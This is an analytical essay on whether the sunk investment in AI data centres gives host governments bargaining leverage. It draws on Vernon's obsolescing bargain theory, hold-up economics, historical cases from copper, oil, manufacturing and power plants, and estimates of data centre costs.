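# The obsolescing bargain and AI data centres: does sunk investment give host governments leverage?

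## What is the obsolescing bargain, and why apply it to data centres?

The obsolescing bargain is a theory in political science about the relations between governments and the foreign companies that invest in their territory. A company has the stronger bargaining position before it builds, because it can still go elsewhere, but loses that advantage to the government once it has invested. The government can then reopen an agreement that looked settled, making the original bargain obsolete. Raymond Vernon of Harvard University gave the theory its name and its best-known form in 1971, with mines and oil fields in mind.

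Similar reasoning has begun to appear in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that a government can more easily regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital in its jurisdiction than with one serving it from another continent. They also expect the countries that provide the infrastructure for training and running AI models to have a substantial say over safety evaluations and permitted uses. If they are right, a country with no leading AI company could gain influence over the technology by hosting data centres. The paper is mainly about where companies choose to build, and the claim about sunk capital is made only in passing. Vernon's theory can be used to test that claim because it explains why, and under what conditions,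 sunk capital should give a government leverage.

A data centre can involve more parties than Vernon's two. The host state is the country, state or province where the data centre stands. The home state is the country where the investing company has its headquarters, which for AI data centres is usually the United States. An AI developer is a company that trains the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A data centre also has an owner, an operator that runs it and a tenant that rents its capacity. One company may fill all three roles and also be an AI developer. But when OpenAI's cloud partners build in the United Kingdom, an example from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, OpenAI is the tenant and much of the capital at risk may belong to someone else. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that such a site remains largely foreign-operated, that the host does not automatically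 control the models trained there, and that a model running locally falls behind unless its provider keeps updating it.

What a host government wants matters as much as whom it bargains with. The governments in the older literature wanted tax revenue, jobs, technology and a share of ownership. A government hosting AI data centres may want those things too, or a contribution to its electricity supply. It may also want security terms, which set conditions for protecting the site, its data and the models stored there, and for reporting incidents. Safety terms reach further into the developer's business by setting conditions on how it tests, trains or releases its models. A theory about who gets the profits of a copper mine does not automatically apply to security and safety terms.

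### Vernon's account

Vernon set out the theory in *Sovereignty at Bay*, which presented the main results of a Harvard research project on multinational companies. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) recounts that he began from a mismatch between the aims and reach of companies and governments. A multinational pursues profit across the world and answers to its shareholders, while a government has economic, social and political aims, answers to its citizens, and has authority only inside its borders. Vernon thought friction between them was inevitable, and he used the obsolescing bargain to explain how it develops in natural resources. The economist Charles Kindleberger had already suggested in 1969 that a host's bargaining strength tends to grow with time.

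Before it invests, a company that wants copper can look for it in several countries, and it has extraction skills that the host lacks. Governments therefore have to offer incentives to attract the investment, as Eden, Lenway and Schuler explain in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. Uncertainty about the project also helps the company. Moran (1974) argued in *The Evolution of Concession Agreements in Underdeveloped Countries* that the first agreements reflect the company's near-monopoly of the skills needed to bring a large project into operation, together with a heavy discount for the risk of failure. Some also reflected the host's ignorance of industry practice and of international tax and accounting. As a result, almost all large resource concessions look highly favourable to the investor in hindsight.

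Once the company has built the mine, it can no longer threaten to take its project elsewhere, and its assets have become what this literature usually calls hostages. The mine has turned out to work, so the risk that justified generous terms has gone. If it is more profitable than either side expected, the host's citizens watch large sums leave for the foreign parent company. Skills also spread from the project into the local economy, and in time local firms may be able to do what only the foreign company could do before. The government comes to think that it is giving more than it gets, an attitude Vernon summarised in a later book as "What have you done for me lately?", and it asks for more. Eden and colleagues put the possible demands on a range from higher taxes to outright expropriation.

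Vernon's sequence combines three causes that need to be separated before it is applied to a new industry. First, the company can't leave, which gives the host the power to reopen the deal. Second, once the risk has passed, the host has a grievance, often a sincere one. If only one prospect in four succeeds, a company must recover the cost of all four from that one, but a government looking only at the successful mine sees a return far above what the mine alone would justify. Third, once the host learns to run the asset, it can credibly threaten to do so without the company that built it. The Carnegie claim depends only on sunk capital. It could hold for a data centre even if the host never learned to run one, though the host would have less leverage than a mining ministry with its own engineers.

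Domestic politics gives host governments a further motive to take more from foreign companies. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal (2015), in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, model a country in which either an elite or the mass of the population governs and must keep the other group just content enough not to revolt. Under full transparency, when the foreign company's share of the resource income falls, every extra dollar that stays in the country goes to the group in power, whether the country is a democracy or an autocracy. In the model, the host also gains, up to a point, by letting the company keep more, because the company then invests more. That point comes sooner as the country develops and needs the company's skills less, so the conflict grows with development.

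### How much the host can take

Economists call this kind of demand hold-up, where one party insists on better terms after the other has made an investment it cannot take back. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal treat the relationship between a host and a resource company as a classic case, and offer their analysis as an economic foundation for Vernon's theory.

The size of the demand depends on what the investor would get by leaving. A sunk cost is spending that the investor cannot recover by selling the asset or moving it elsewhere. The exit value is what it could still get for its assets if it left, after the cost of removal and lost time. Suppose that the host takes as much as it can every year and that the investor knows this. At the start of a year the investor can leave with today's exit value and earn interest on it at a rate r. If it stays, it collects the year's surplus, meaning revenue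 less running costs, minus whatever levy T the host imposes. At the end of the year it holds an asset worth no more to it than next year's exit value, because the host will go on taking everything above that. The investor stays as long as staying pays at least as much as leaving, so the largest levy that does not drive it out is:

T = surplus + next year's exit value − (1 + r) × today's exit value

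Suppose a mine cost 100 to build and yields a surplus of 20 a year. Its lorries and pumps would sell for 5 whenever the company left, and the interest rate is 10%. The largest annual levy the company would accept rather than leave is 20 + 5 − 5.5, or 19.5, where 5.5 is what the 5 would be worth after a year's interest. The company would then keep 0.5 a year, which is a 10% return on the equipment's resale value but only 0.5% on the 100 it spent. The construction cost doesn't affect the largest levy it would accept.

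A host can take less when the asset is mobile. If the same investor could sell its equipment for 80, in this year or the next, the largest levy would fall to 12. If the resale value were 80 today and 70 in a year's time, the largest levy would fall to 2, because the owner would lose 10 by waiting. An owner whose asset is losing resale value quickly therefore has a reason to leave at once. The host's leverage depends on the gap between what the asset earns where it stands and what it would fetch elsewhere, not on the size of the investment.

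In other words, the host can take the surplus minus the investor's cost of staying another year. That cost is a year's interest on the exit value plus the fall in the exit value over the year. This is the textbook "user cost" of capital, interest plus depreciation, which also appears in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990). An investor calculates it on the full price of the plant when deciding whether to build, but on the exit value when deciding whether to stay.

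The formula assumes that the host can see the true surplus, faces no court or pressure from the investor's home state, and does not care whether anyone invests again. It also assumes that the host taxes the plant but does not seize it, so the most it can take is 19.5. In Thomas and Worrall's model, a government that expropriates a plant it cannot operate gets the current output plus the scrap value, so a host willing to seize the plant could also take the scrap value of 5.

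### Investors who see it coming

An investor that expected to earn only 0.5 a year on an outlay of 100 would not build the mine. Before construction, it needs 10 a year to earn its 10%, so it would agree to a tax of up to 10. After construction, it will accept a tax of up to 19.5. Building first and bargaining later therefore puts the difference of 9.5 a year at risk. The investor can rely on a government's promise not to take that money only to the extent that the government has reasons to keep the promise.

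The economist Paul Grout formally analysed the consequences in 1984. He wrote about shareholders and workers, but the structure is the same for investors and host governments. In Thomas and Worrall's summary, binding contracts are too costly to write or enforce, so the two sides bargain over the proceeds once the capital is in place. If the workers have any bargaining power, they capture part of the return on the capital. Shareholders foresee this and invest too little.

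Grout's result holds even if the host takes only an even share. Suppose that a government and a mining company split evenly whatever the mine earns above the company's 0.5. With a yearly surplus of 20, the company gets 10.25, just over the 10 it needs, so it builds. With a surplus of 18, it would get only 9.25, so it does not build, although the mine would have earned nearly twice what the capital required. Under an even split, every mine with a yearly surplus between 10 and 19.5 goes unbuilt, and the host loses the tax, jobs and other benefits. Its power over sunk capital is therefore partly a handicap, and a government may do better by finding a way to limit that power.

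### Why a patient host restrains itself

In Grout's model, investment happens once. Most governments hope for further investment, and that hope can deter them from breaking an agreement even where no court could. In Thomas and Worrall's model of this situation, the company decides in every period how much to invest, chance determines the output, and the host either takes its agreed share or confiscates everything. If it confiscates, the company never invests there again. Since nobody can enforce the contract, it has to be self-enforcing, which means that at every date each side must expect to gain more by keeping to it than by breaking it.

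Their worked example shows how patient the host must be. The efficient investment is 1 per period, which yields an output of 4 half the time and nothing the other half. If the host's share in a good period is 2, the company just covers its costs on average. A host that confiscates the whole output in a good period gains an extra 2 immediately but gives up an average of 1 in every later period. The loss is at least as large as the gain if the host values a dollar next period at two-thirds or more of a dollar today. If the host is less patient, investment in this example stays permanently below the efficient level. Under other assumptions about output, a sufficiently impatient host gets no investment at all.

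The company can do better than a constant share, because only payments still to come restrain a government. At first it invests little and pays the host nothing, but promises to pay later. As the promised payments draw near, the host has more to lose by confiscating, so the company can safely invest more. Thomas and Worrall's formulas give the following path when both sides value next period's dollar at 87.5 cents and the company sets the opening terms. The returns are totals over all future periods, discounted to the date in question.

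| | Investment | Company's expected returns | Host's expected returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.26 | 5.57 | 1.81 |
| After one good period | 0.43 | 5.43 | 2.32 |
| After two good periods | 0.70 | 4.97 | 2.98 |
| After three good periods | 1.00 | 4.44 | 3.56 |

The company's expected returns fall and the host's rise, as in Vernon's account, but the mechanism is quite different. In the basic version of the model, all capital wears out within a single period, so the company is never trapped by old plant. Its share shrinks because both sides planned this at the outset, in exchange for the host's good behaviour. This makes the historical evidence harder to interpret, because a government whose share of a project rises over the years may be exploiting sunk capital or may be collecting what both sides expected from the start.

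One weak point in the model is the investor's threat never to return after a confiscation. Both sides would usually gain by starting again, and a host that knows this has less to fear. Thomas and Worrall therefore work out a version with a punishment that the two sides would have no joint interest in cancelling. The path keeps its shape, but the host must be more patient. In a simpler example without uncertainty, the host must value next period's dollar at 71 cents or more, instead of 50, for efficient investment to be possible.

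The model implies that a government with one large data centre and hopes of more would be wise to take less than the levy formula gives. The temptation to take more is strongest when the government expects no further investment.

### From mines to data centres

*Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains* (Eden and Molot, 2002) points out that Vernon's original model assumed a developing country and a company that came for its natural resources. Later scholars extended the model to manufacturing and to rich countries, with much weaker results. In the early 2000s, Eden and colleagues reported a widespread view in their field that the theory had outlived its usefulness, because companies had mostly managed to protect their bargains. Eden and colleagues disagreed in part. They wanted to keep the analysis of each side's goals, resources and constraints, but drop the assumptions that the decisive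 bargain takes place at entry and that it then decays. In their version, companies and governments bargain repeatedly over many policies, and either side may gain ground.

Digital companies looked like an even less promising case. Oleg Abdurashitov, who headed the chief executive's office at the cybersecurity company Kaspersky, argued in *The Obsolescing Bargain Model and the Digital Economy* (c. 2020) that data companies, unlike oil companies, do not depend on local labour or suppliers and can enter or leave a market relatively cheaply. Some collect a country's data without being present there. In the terms of the levy formula, very little of their value is sunk, so the host government has almost no investment to use as leverage. Abdurashitov nevertheless thought that power was moving towards governments because they control access to their citizens' data, and he read the spread of data-localisation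 laws as a sign of this. That leverage comes from control over a market, so a government has it whether or not the company owns buildings or servers in the country.

The essay predates the AI building boom. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the largest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP. A business that could once leave easily now owns or rents buildings, substations and cooling plant that it cannot move. The chips inside them may be easier to move.

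The first stage of Vernon's account is already easy to see in data centres. The law firm Clifford Chance warned in 2026 that investment may move to more flexible jurisdictions if regulation grows too heavy or approvals too slow, and said developers of AI training sites are especially free to choose where to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. The United Arab Emirates came first, but its advantage over the United States was only about 3.5% of the project's lifetime value. A year's delay costs an American site about 5.5%, enough to drop the United States from second place to fifth. Because the countries are so close, an investor that has not yet built can respond to a burdensome demand by considering another country.

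## Where has the theory held, and where has it failed?

Vernon's theory has held up best in mining and oil, the industries he had in mind. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, governments of copper- and oil-exporting countries raised their share of the proceeds and then took over the mines and oil fields. The results are much more mixed in manufacturing and electricity.

### Copper in Chile

Two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott, owned Chile's largest copper mines. In the late 1950s these mines supplied over 80% of the government's foreign-currency revenue, according to *Expropriation Without Compensation* (Edwards, 2025), a history of their nationalisation.

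Chile's terms for the copper companies became tougher in some ways and easier in others. Until 1955 the companies paid a flat 65% tax on profits. A new copper law then set the rate at 75% for companies whose output stayed below a threshold, falling gradually to 50% for those that doubled their output. It also allowed sales to socialist countries, which had been banned. Chile therefore gained a say in where the copper went and a chance of more revenue while the mines were still privately owned.

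Kennecott's officials disappointed Chile by telling its Congress that the company planned no substantial new investment, whatever the incentives. Moran (1973), in *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations*, argues that this refusal strengthened Chile's resolve to take over Kennecott's mine, El Teniente, once Chileans had the skills to run it. In Thomas and Worrall's model, the prospect of further investment is what restrains a host, and Kennecott had just removed that prospect. Meanwhile, the companies were training Chileans who could replace them. Norman Gall, writing in *Dissent*, described the experienced Chilean staff that had developed within both firms.

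The price of copper rose from 31 cents a pound in 1964 to 47.5 cents in 1969, and the Chilean left complained that foreigners were sharing the windfall. The government responded by buying stakes in the mines. In 1967 it bought 51% of El Teniente from Kennecott, which kept the management and lent the new joint venture $80 million for expansion. In 1969 Anaconda agreed to sell 51% of its two main mines, Chuquicamata and El Salvador, for government bonds. New tax rules gave Chile 91% of any revenue from prices above 60 cents a pound.

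These agreements lasted until July 1971, when the Chilean Congress unanimously approved a constitutional amendment that nationalised the large mines and cancelled the contracts of the 1960s. President Salvador Allende's government offered the companies the book value of the mines minus "excessive profits", which it defined as annual profits above 12% of book value since 1955. Under this formula, the owners of the three biggest mines owed Chile $388.5 million.

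Chile's grievance had some basis, but Chile overstated it. The state copper company, Codelco, calculated that Anaconda had earned an average of 22% a year in Chile between 1955 and 1959. Using the accounts that Anaconda filed in New York, Edwards puts the figure at 12.5%, against 7.9% worldwide. Part of the return that Chile called excessive was also fair compensation for the risk of expropriation, which had now happened. By Edwards's formula, an investor who would accept 11.6% in a safe country needs about 17.5% in a country with a 10% chance of expropriation and compensation for half the value (the paper itself prints 22%).

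Chile was able to run the mines. Moran reports that output in 1971 was about 712,000 tonnes, far below the 1,054,000 planned under private management but 13% above the companies' best year. Unit costs reportedly rose substantially. The timing was also poor, because new mines were opening elsewhere and copper was becoming abundant. The United States voted against World Bank loans to Chile. Moran (1975) argues in *Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence*, a book-length study of the case, that taking control exposes the country to new dangers as well as new opportunities.

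Eden and colleagues cite Chile as evidence that companies can protect themselves even in mining. In their summary of Moran's work, Kennecott had built alliances at home and abroad and recovered nearly all its investment, while Anaconda had no domestic allies and got nothing. Moran credited Kennecott with at least $93 million, or $80 million plus interest. That closely matches the debt Chile already owed it from the 1967 deal, and Kennecott was still claiming about $178 million for its remaining share of the El Teniente mine. The contrast with Anaconda is also complicated by the settlements both companies reached with the new government after a military coup in 1973. According to Edwards, Anaconda received $253 million of the $325 million it claimed, and Kennecott $68 million of $276 million. Kennecott's precautions seem to have protected its loan much better than its stake in the mine.

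The coup brought free-market economists into government, and some of them wanted to sell Codelco. Multinational Monitor (1982) describes how officers who regarded minerals as a matter of national security resisted them, and the four largest mines stayed with the state. Foreign companies could still invest in new deposits. *Three Recent Mineral Development Agreements In South America* discusses an agreement Chile signed with St. Joe Minerals in 1977, but adds that the region's governments had generally had little success in winning investors back.

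### Oil in Venezuela and the Middle East

Saudi Arabia started from far worse terms. In 1933 King Abdul Aziz ibn Saud gave Standard Oil of California exclusive rights to 320,000 square miles for 60 years, in return for a loan that *Time* magazine put at $170,327.50. The companies that later shared this concession operated it as Aramco, the Arabian American Oil Company.

Venezuela set a new standard in the 1940s by obtaining half of the oil companies' profits. Penn State's *The Prize Chapter 22 Overview*, a course page on Daniel Yergin's history of oil, notes that Venezuela achieved its aims without nationalisation and that Saudi Arabia followed its example. The UN Centre on Transnational Corporations dates the Saudi agreement to 30 December 1950. *Time* reported that an even split of Aramco's 1950 profits of $180 million was worth $90 million to the king, compared with $60 million under the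 old royalty of 34 cents a barrel. When Iraq's prime minister threatened nationalisation soon afterwards, the Iraq Petroleum Company offered an even split within 24 hours.

These governments could not yet run an oil industry, but they knew what their neighbours were getting. News from other countries could also discourage them. When Mexico nationalised its oil in 1938 and Iran in 1951, the foreign companies shut both countries out of world markets. Kobrin's *Diffusion as an Explanation of Oil Nationalization* (1985) argues that this deterred other governments. Iran's attempt ended under what the Elcano Royal Institute's *Oil Nationalism, the Oil Industry and Energy Security Concerns* calls massive political pressure from Britain and the United States.

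In 1971, North African governments nationalised oil production and showed others that it could be done. Mahdavi (2014) tested this domino effect statistically over a longer period than Kobrin had, and found that a nationalisation became substantially more likely once another country had gone first and reduced the risk of retaliation. Saudi Arabia took a 25% share of Aramco in 1973 and owned all of it by 1980. Venezuela completed the takeover of its oil industry in 1976. By then the exporters also had a joint organisation, OPEC. *Typical World Petroleum Arrangements*, a chapter on petroleum law, credits OPEC with speeding up the process.

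Finding buyers was at least as important as learning to drill. Press reports collected by Moran show that after Iraq's nationalisation in 1972, the companies threatened legal action against anyone who bought the oil. Japan held off until there was a settlement, but France secured a ten-year supply, which gave Iraq a way round the boycott. By 1980 state oil companies were selling well over half of the crude oil on world markets. *Nationalizing Oil in the 1970s* concludes that power in the industry came mainly from control of the reserves, not from technical skill, management or capital.

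Middle Eastern oil producers gained ownership well before they gained technical knowledge. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, which compares oil with AI, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) report that these producers had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machinery, while engineering and research stayed abroad. They still depended on foreign expertise after nationalisation. This weakens the third cause in Vernon's account, the host's ability to run the asset itself. Chile had trained staff, but the oil states could take ownership first and keep hiring foreigners for the work they could not do themselves.

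Kobrin (1987) notes in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* that oil companies also recovered some bargaining power through new technology, because drilling in deep water and extracting the last oil from old fields required skills that hosts lacked. In Canada, Eden and colleagues report, foreign oil companies defeated the National Energy Program of the 1980s by enlisting the American government, cancelling new investments and moving their rigs out of the country. The companies could withdraw much of the equipment needed to find more oil, even though the deposits themselves were fixed in place.

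### Factories

Manufacturers tend to have smaller, more easily moved plants than mining companies, and their know-how tends to be harder to copy. Kobrin tested whether manufacturers face the same decline in bargaining power, using data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. The parent companies were large firms with at least a fifth of their sales abroad. Kobrin left out mining and oil companies, conglomerates that fitted no single industry, and industries such as aircraft that mainly export.

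Kobrin measured a company's success by the percentage of each subsidiary it still owned. Many host governments wanted local investors to hold a stake, so a company that kept full ownership had probably resisted that pressure. A survey Kobrin cites supports this reading. In developing countries, 57% of respondents said government pressure had been a reason for entering a joint venture, against 17% in developed countries. Kobrin then used regression to relate the ownership share to characteristics of the company, the industry and the host country.

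Kobrin's results supported half of Vernon's theory. Ownership depended on what each side had that the other needed, as a bargaining account predicts. But Kobrin found no built-in tendency for manufacturers' bargains to obsolesce. Power could shift to the host where technology was mature and the subsidiary was not closely tied into a global production network. Where technology kept changing and global integration was spreading, the bargain would obsolesce very slowly, and the company's relative power might even grow.

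Both of those conditions matter for AI. A host that wants access to the newest models or chips has to keep dealing with the companies that supply them, and a data centre serving users worldwide is worth less if its owner cuts it off from the rest of the company's systems. Kobrin's reasoning is weaker for a host that only wants tax revenue, because such a government may not care much whether the hardware is the latest as long as the site still makes money.

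Ownership is a rough measure of bargaining success in this study, because a 60% stake is a poor result for a company that wanted full ownership but close to what a company seeking two-thirds wanted. Kobrin also compared different subsidiaries instead of tracking the same ones over time, so the conclusions about change are partly inferred. Brazil and Mexico supplied a third of the cases, but the findings held when Kobrin allowed for that.

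*Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory* (Vachani, 1995) did follow companies over time, specifically American, British and other European manufacturers in India. It separated two kinds of success that Kobrin's measure combines: how large a share a company owned at a given date and how much of its original share it kept. It tested nine possible explanations for each and accounted for the benefits companies received from the government in exchange for giving up shares.

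In India the bargain did obsolesce over the fifteen years after the government passed restrictive legislation. American companies kept less of their ownership than European ones. Some factors that earlier research had linked to high ownership mattered less for keeping it, or had a different effect, so evidence from a single date is an unreliable guide to how a bargain will develop. The two studies' findings on technology agree, though. According to Eden and colleagues' summary, companies with more advanced technology and larger investments were better at keeping their share.

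A determined government can reopen bargains in manufacturing too, as India did through legislation. It did not have to wait for its bargaining position against each company to improve. Companies that wanted to keep selling to Indian customers had reason to comply, so India's leverage came more from its market than from the factories.

Mexico's experience with foreign carmakers was almost the reverse of Vernon's sequence. According to Eden and colleagues, Bennett and Sharpe (1979) found that the government was strongest when the companies wanted to enter the Mexican market. Once the carmakers had sunk their investment, they had domestic allies in the local suppliers and dealers, who depended on them and would lose if the government pushed too hard. The government also still wanted the further technology they promised.

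### Power plants

Private power plants are the closest infrastructure parallel to data centres. They are large, fixed and expensive, and many depend on a long-term contract with a state-owned company. Woodhouse's *The Obsolescing Bargain Redux* (2006) reports the conclusions of a Stanford University study of such plants in developing countries, most of them built by foreign investors. Investment in these plants grew sharply in the 1990s, then collapsed after the Asian financial crisis.

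Argentina changed the terms for a whole sector at once. It privatised its electricity system in 1992, and by 1995 the wholesale price had fallen from $41 to $22 per megawatt-hour. When the economy collapsed in 2002, the government ended the peso's fixed exchange rate with the dollar and converted all infrastructure contracts into pesos. Investors' revenues fell sharply, and they filed almost thirty arbitration claims across all sectors, according to Woodhouse's companion paper, *IPP Study Case Selection and Project Outcomes* (2006). The private power stations kept selling electricity throughout the dispute. Their owners were earning less than planned, but they could not move the plants and preferred some revenue to none.

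Termoceará, a 290-megawatt gas plant in northern Brazil, shows how quickly a generous contract can become a burden. An American utility and a Brazilian firm developed it during the electricity shortage of 2001–02, when the spot price was around $600 per megawatt-hour. To attract them, the state oil company Petrobras guaranteed the plant a minimum revenue. By the time it opened in late 2002, the spot price had fallen to $18, and Petrobras was paying heavily for a plant that sold little electricity. In January 2005 Petrobras persuaded a court to divert its payments into an account until the dispute was settled, but the owners had the order overturned. In mid-2005 Petrobras bought the plant, which had cost $100 million to build, for $137 million, including its debts.

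The Brazilian case fits Vernon's theory in its shortage, generous terms and regret, but not in its outcome. The guarantee was paid for three years, and Woodhouse judges that the investors made a modest profit. Brazil's courts enforced the contract against Petrobras, a state-owned company, which then had to pay to end it.

Two other Brazilian plants suggest that a government or the public reopens a deal when it becomes expensive for voters. The plants were equally immovable, and both sold power to associated distribution companies that could pass the full cost on to customers. Norte Fluminense supplied too little of Rio de Janeiro's electricity to affect bills much, and its owner had no trouble. Termopernambuco supplied a much larger share of the electricity in the state of Pernambuco and raised the power tariff there by 17%. Consumers sued, and a federal judge told the regulator to cut the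 distributor's requested increase from 24.4% to 7.4%.

The parallel with data centres is imperfect because they may sell their services to customers in other countries. A power plant sells to the local grid, so the host controls its market as well as its site, but the host may have less control over the data centre revenue it wants to share. Data centres do buy electricity from the grid, and rising bills could still cause a political backlash, as they did in Pernambuco.

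### Two revisions of the theory

Results like these led scholars to revise the theory in two main ways. Eden and colleagues proposed one of these revisions, the political bargaining model, in which companies and governments bargain repeatedly and their goals may differ without conflicting. For example, a company might want a good location and a government might want a more competitive economy, and one project can provide both. The constraints on each side include earlier contracts, pressure from domestic groups and international agreements. Eden and colleagues treat Vernon's sequence as a special case of this model, which they call useful but rare.

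They also measure success differently. Earlier studies mostly counted ownership shares, but in their model the winner is the side that comes closest to getting what it wanted. This suits AI better, because a government that obtained a right to inspect safety tests would have won something important without owning any part of the data centre. Their model also covers bargaining among several firms. When Asian carmakers arrived in Canada, they upset the existing arrangement between the government and the American carmakers, and the two groups of carmakers competed for favourable treatment. AI companies in the same host country might likewise want different policies.

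A model in which either side may win is harder to prove wrong than Vernon's version, which makes a clear prediction that evidence can contradict. The flexible model is more useful for working out what to look at in a particular case than for predicting what will happen.

Ramamurti (2001), in *The Obsolescing ‘Bargaining Model’?*, argues that the traditional model leaves out the investor's home state. In the two-tier version, the home and host governments first bargain with each other, directly or through international institutions, and set general rules for foreign investment, which may include investment treaties. The host government and the company then negotiate over a particular project within those rules. A host may therefore have a strong position against a company but little freedom to use it. Canada's experience fits this account, since the oil companies got help from Washington.

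Investment rules became friendlier to investors. Wint (2005), in *Has the obsolescing bargain obsolesced?*, cites United Nations figures showing that 95% of the changes in countries' investment policies between 1991 and 2002 were in a liberal direction. But disputes continued. Argentina converted its contracts in the same period, which affected investors it had spent a decade attracting. A liberal investment policy shows that a government wants new investors, but in a crisis that government may still take more from those already there.

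### What carries over from oil to AI

Few authors have compared these older bargains with AI. Yew and colleagues come close, although they study the sale of "sovereign AI", the chips, cloud services and models that companies market to governments as a route to national control. They compare these offers with the arrangements that British and American oil companies made in the Middle East before nationalisation, and argue that formal ownership can hide continued dependence.

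Yew and colleagues give the example of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which answered disputes over profits in Iran with complicated formulas for the royalties it owed. The formulas turned a political argument about who should control the oil into a technical one about payments, and put some questions beyond negotiation. Yew and colleagues see a similar risk when cloud companies present encryption and local data storage as "sovereignty controls", because the company may still decide how the service works and when to withdraw it.

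Contracts in the 1970s gave oil-producing states more formal control, but many could not inspect the companies' operations or scrutinise what they found. Without that capacity, a country might have no more than "token authority", according to an assessment that Yew and colleagues quote. Security and safety terms are harder to check than tax payments, because a government that demands safety tests needs people who can tell whether the tests were any good. Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technical knowledge reaches the host, and distinguishing general skills from training in one supplier's products. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has trained over 100,000 developers in India as part of its sovereign AI programme. How much leverage that gives India depends partly on whether those developers could work without Nvidia's tools.

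Yew and colleagues concede that oil companies had to go where the oil was and pay host governments for access, whereas AI companies present themselves as bringing the valuable resource with them and able to build it in any country. They warn that this picture can conceal what AI companies take in return, including land, electricity and data, but the difference still weakens the host's bargaining position. Saudi Arabia could offer oil reserves that few other countries had, while a government with a data centre offers a place to run chips that it probably did not make, which several other countries could also offer.

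The main lesson of the 1970s was that control of the reserves outweighed technical skill, and it therefore does not transfer easily to AI. The closest equivalent to those reserves would be a site with something scarce, such as a large power supply available years earlier than anywhere else. Where a host has no such site, the AI developer is closer to Kobrin's manufacturers, whose changing technology gave the host a reason to keep them content.

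### When do bargains obsolesce?

The evidence suggests seven conditions that make a bargain more likely to obsolesce. Chile in 1971 met the first six fairly well. No single condition is decisive, and the oil states succeeded even though they only partly met the third.

- **The asset is hard to move and valuable where it stands.** Copper mines met this condition, but the rigs that left Canada did not.
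- **The host no longer needs much from the company.** A promise of new technology or further investment gives the government a reason to keep the bargain.
- **Someone else can run the asset.** The host may have its own trained staff, as Chile did, or be able to hire foreign experts.
- **The output can be sold without the company.** Iran failed on this point in 1951, whereas Iraq found a buyer in France in 1972.
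- **The asset works on its own.** A subsidiary that depends on the company's global network loses value when the host cuts it off.
- **The deal is unpopular and the company has few local allies.** Higher electricity bills turned consumers against a plant in Pernambuco, while Mexico's carmakers could count on their suppliers and dealers.
- **The host can withstand retaliation.** The home state may cut off loans, and other investors may stay away. Oil producers found this easier to face once another country had gone first.

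## How much of an AI data centre is sunk?

Most of the money spent on an AI data centre buys computing equipment, which the owner could in principle ship to another country. The building and its power supply have to stay. The host's leverage therefore depends on how much the owner would lose by moving the equipment, and on how soon it would have replaced that equipment anyway.

### What a gigawatt costs

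The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear power plant, and the largest planned AI sites will draw several. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026) puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site at about $41 billion. The estimate starts from a 200-megawatt campus for training AI models, which needs $2.2 billion for the building and its fittings, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure such as substations, and $5.6 billion for computing equipment.

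Other recent estimates run from about $35 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. The brokerage Bernstein estimates $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, depending on the chips (金融界, *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元*, 2026, a Chinese financial news report). Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, estimates up to $47 billion (Wccftech, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says about $50 billion (EconoTimes, *Huang Says Telecom Infrastructure Could Support Distributed AI Networks*, 2026).

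Much of the gap between Foxconn's and Bernstein's estimates comes from the price of a rack, a cabinet of closely linked chips. Foxconn assumed up to 3,557 racks at roughly $9.1 million each. Bernstein had used the same price for Nvidia's newest racks but lowered its estimate to $7.52 million in October. At the lower price, Foxconn's site would cost about $41 billion too.

Analysts also differ on how much of the total is computing equipment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite Bank of America research that puts it at about 80%, leaving 20% for engineering, construction, electrical systems, cooling and generators. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures give 68%. A model of the yearly cost of a typical American one-gigawatt site, by the research group Epoch AI, implies about 70%. Somewhere between a fifth and a third of the outlay must therefore stay behind.

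The costs in this table, apart from land, are Van Nieuwerburgh's, scaled up to a gigawatt.

| Part | Cost per gigawatt | How long it lasts | What the owner could take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Well under $1 billion | Does not wear out | Nothing, but it can sell the land |
| Building, cooling and electrical fittings | $11 billion | Ten years or more | Generators and some other equipment |
| Power infrastructure | $2 billion | Ten years or more | Very little |
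| Chips, servers and networking | $28 billion | Three to six years before replacement | Most of it, at a loss |

### The part that stays behind

Land accounts for only $13 million of the roughly $8.5 billion annual cost in Epoch's model, according to 金融界's *图解｜建造并运营一座数据中心有多“烧钱”？* (2026).

Selling the building to another data-centre company would not protect the owner from the host government, because the buyer would face the same government and would pay only for the income it expected to keep. The exit value in the levy formula therefore includes only the value of what the owner can remove and what the land would fetch for another use.

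Some of the power and cooling equipment is removable. An earlier Bernstein breakdown, reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, attributes about 6% of total spending to generators and turbines, 5% to transformers, and 4% each to backup power supplies and cooling. Gas turbines should be easy to resell, since the manufacturer GE Vernova has sold out through 2028. Large transformers are also scarce, but manufacturers build them to order for a particular site, so a used one may not suit another buyer. The concrete, pipework and grid connection have no value elsewhere.

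Buildings can also go out of date. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that a traditional rack used 5 to 10 kilowatts, while one of Nvidia's recent AI racks uses about 142 and needs liquid cooling, so many existing data centres would need extensive retrofits. Power needs are still rising, from about 170 kilowatts of site power per rack at the campus Van Nieuwerburgh describes to about 280 for the next generation, calculated from Foxconn's figures. A hall that suits today's chips may need expensive work before it can take their successors, so it gives the owner less reason to stay.

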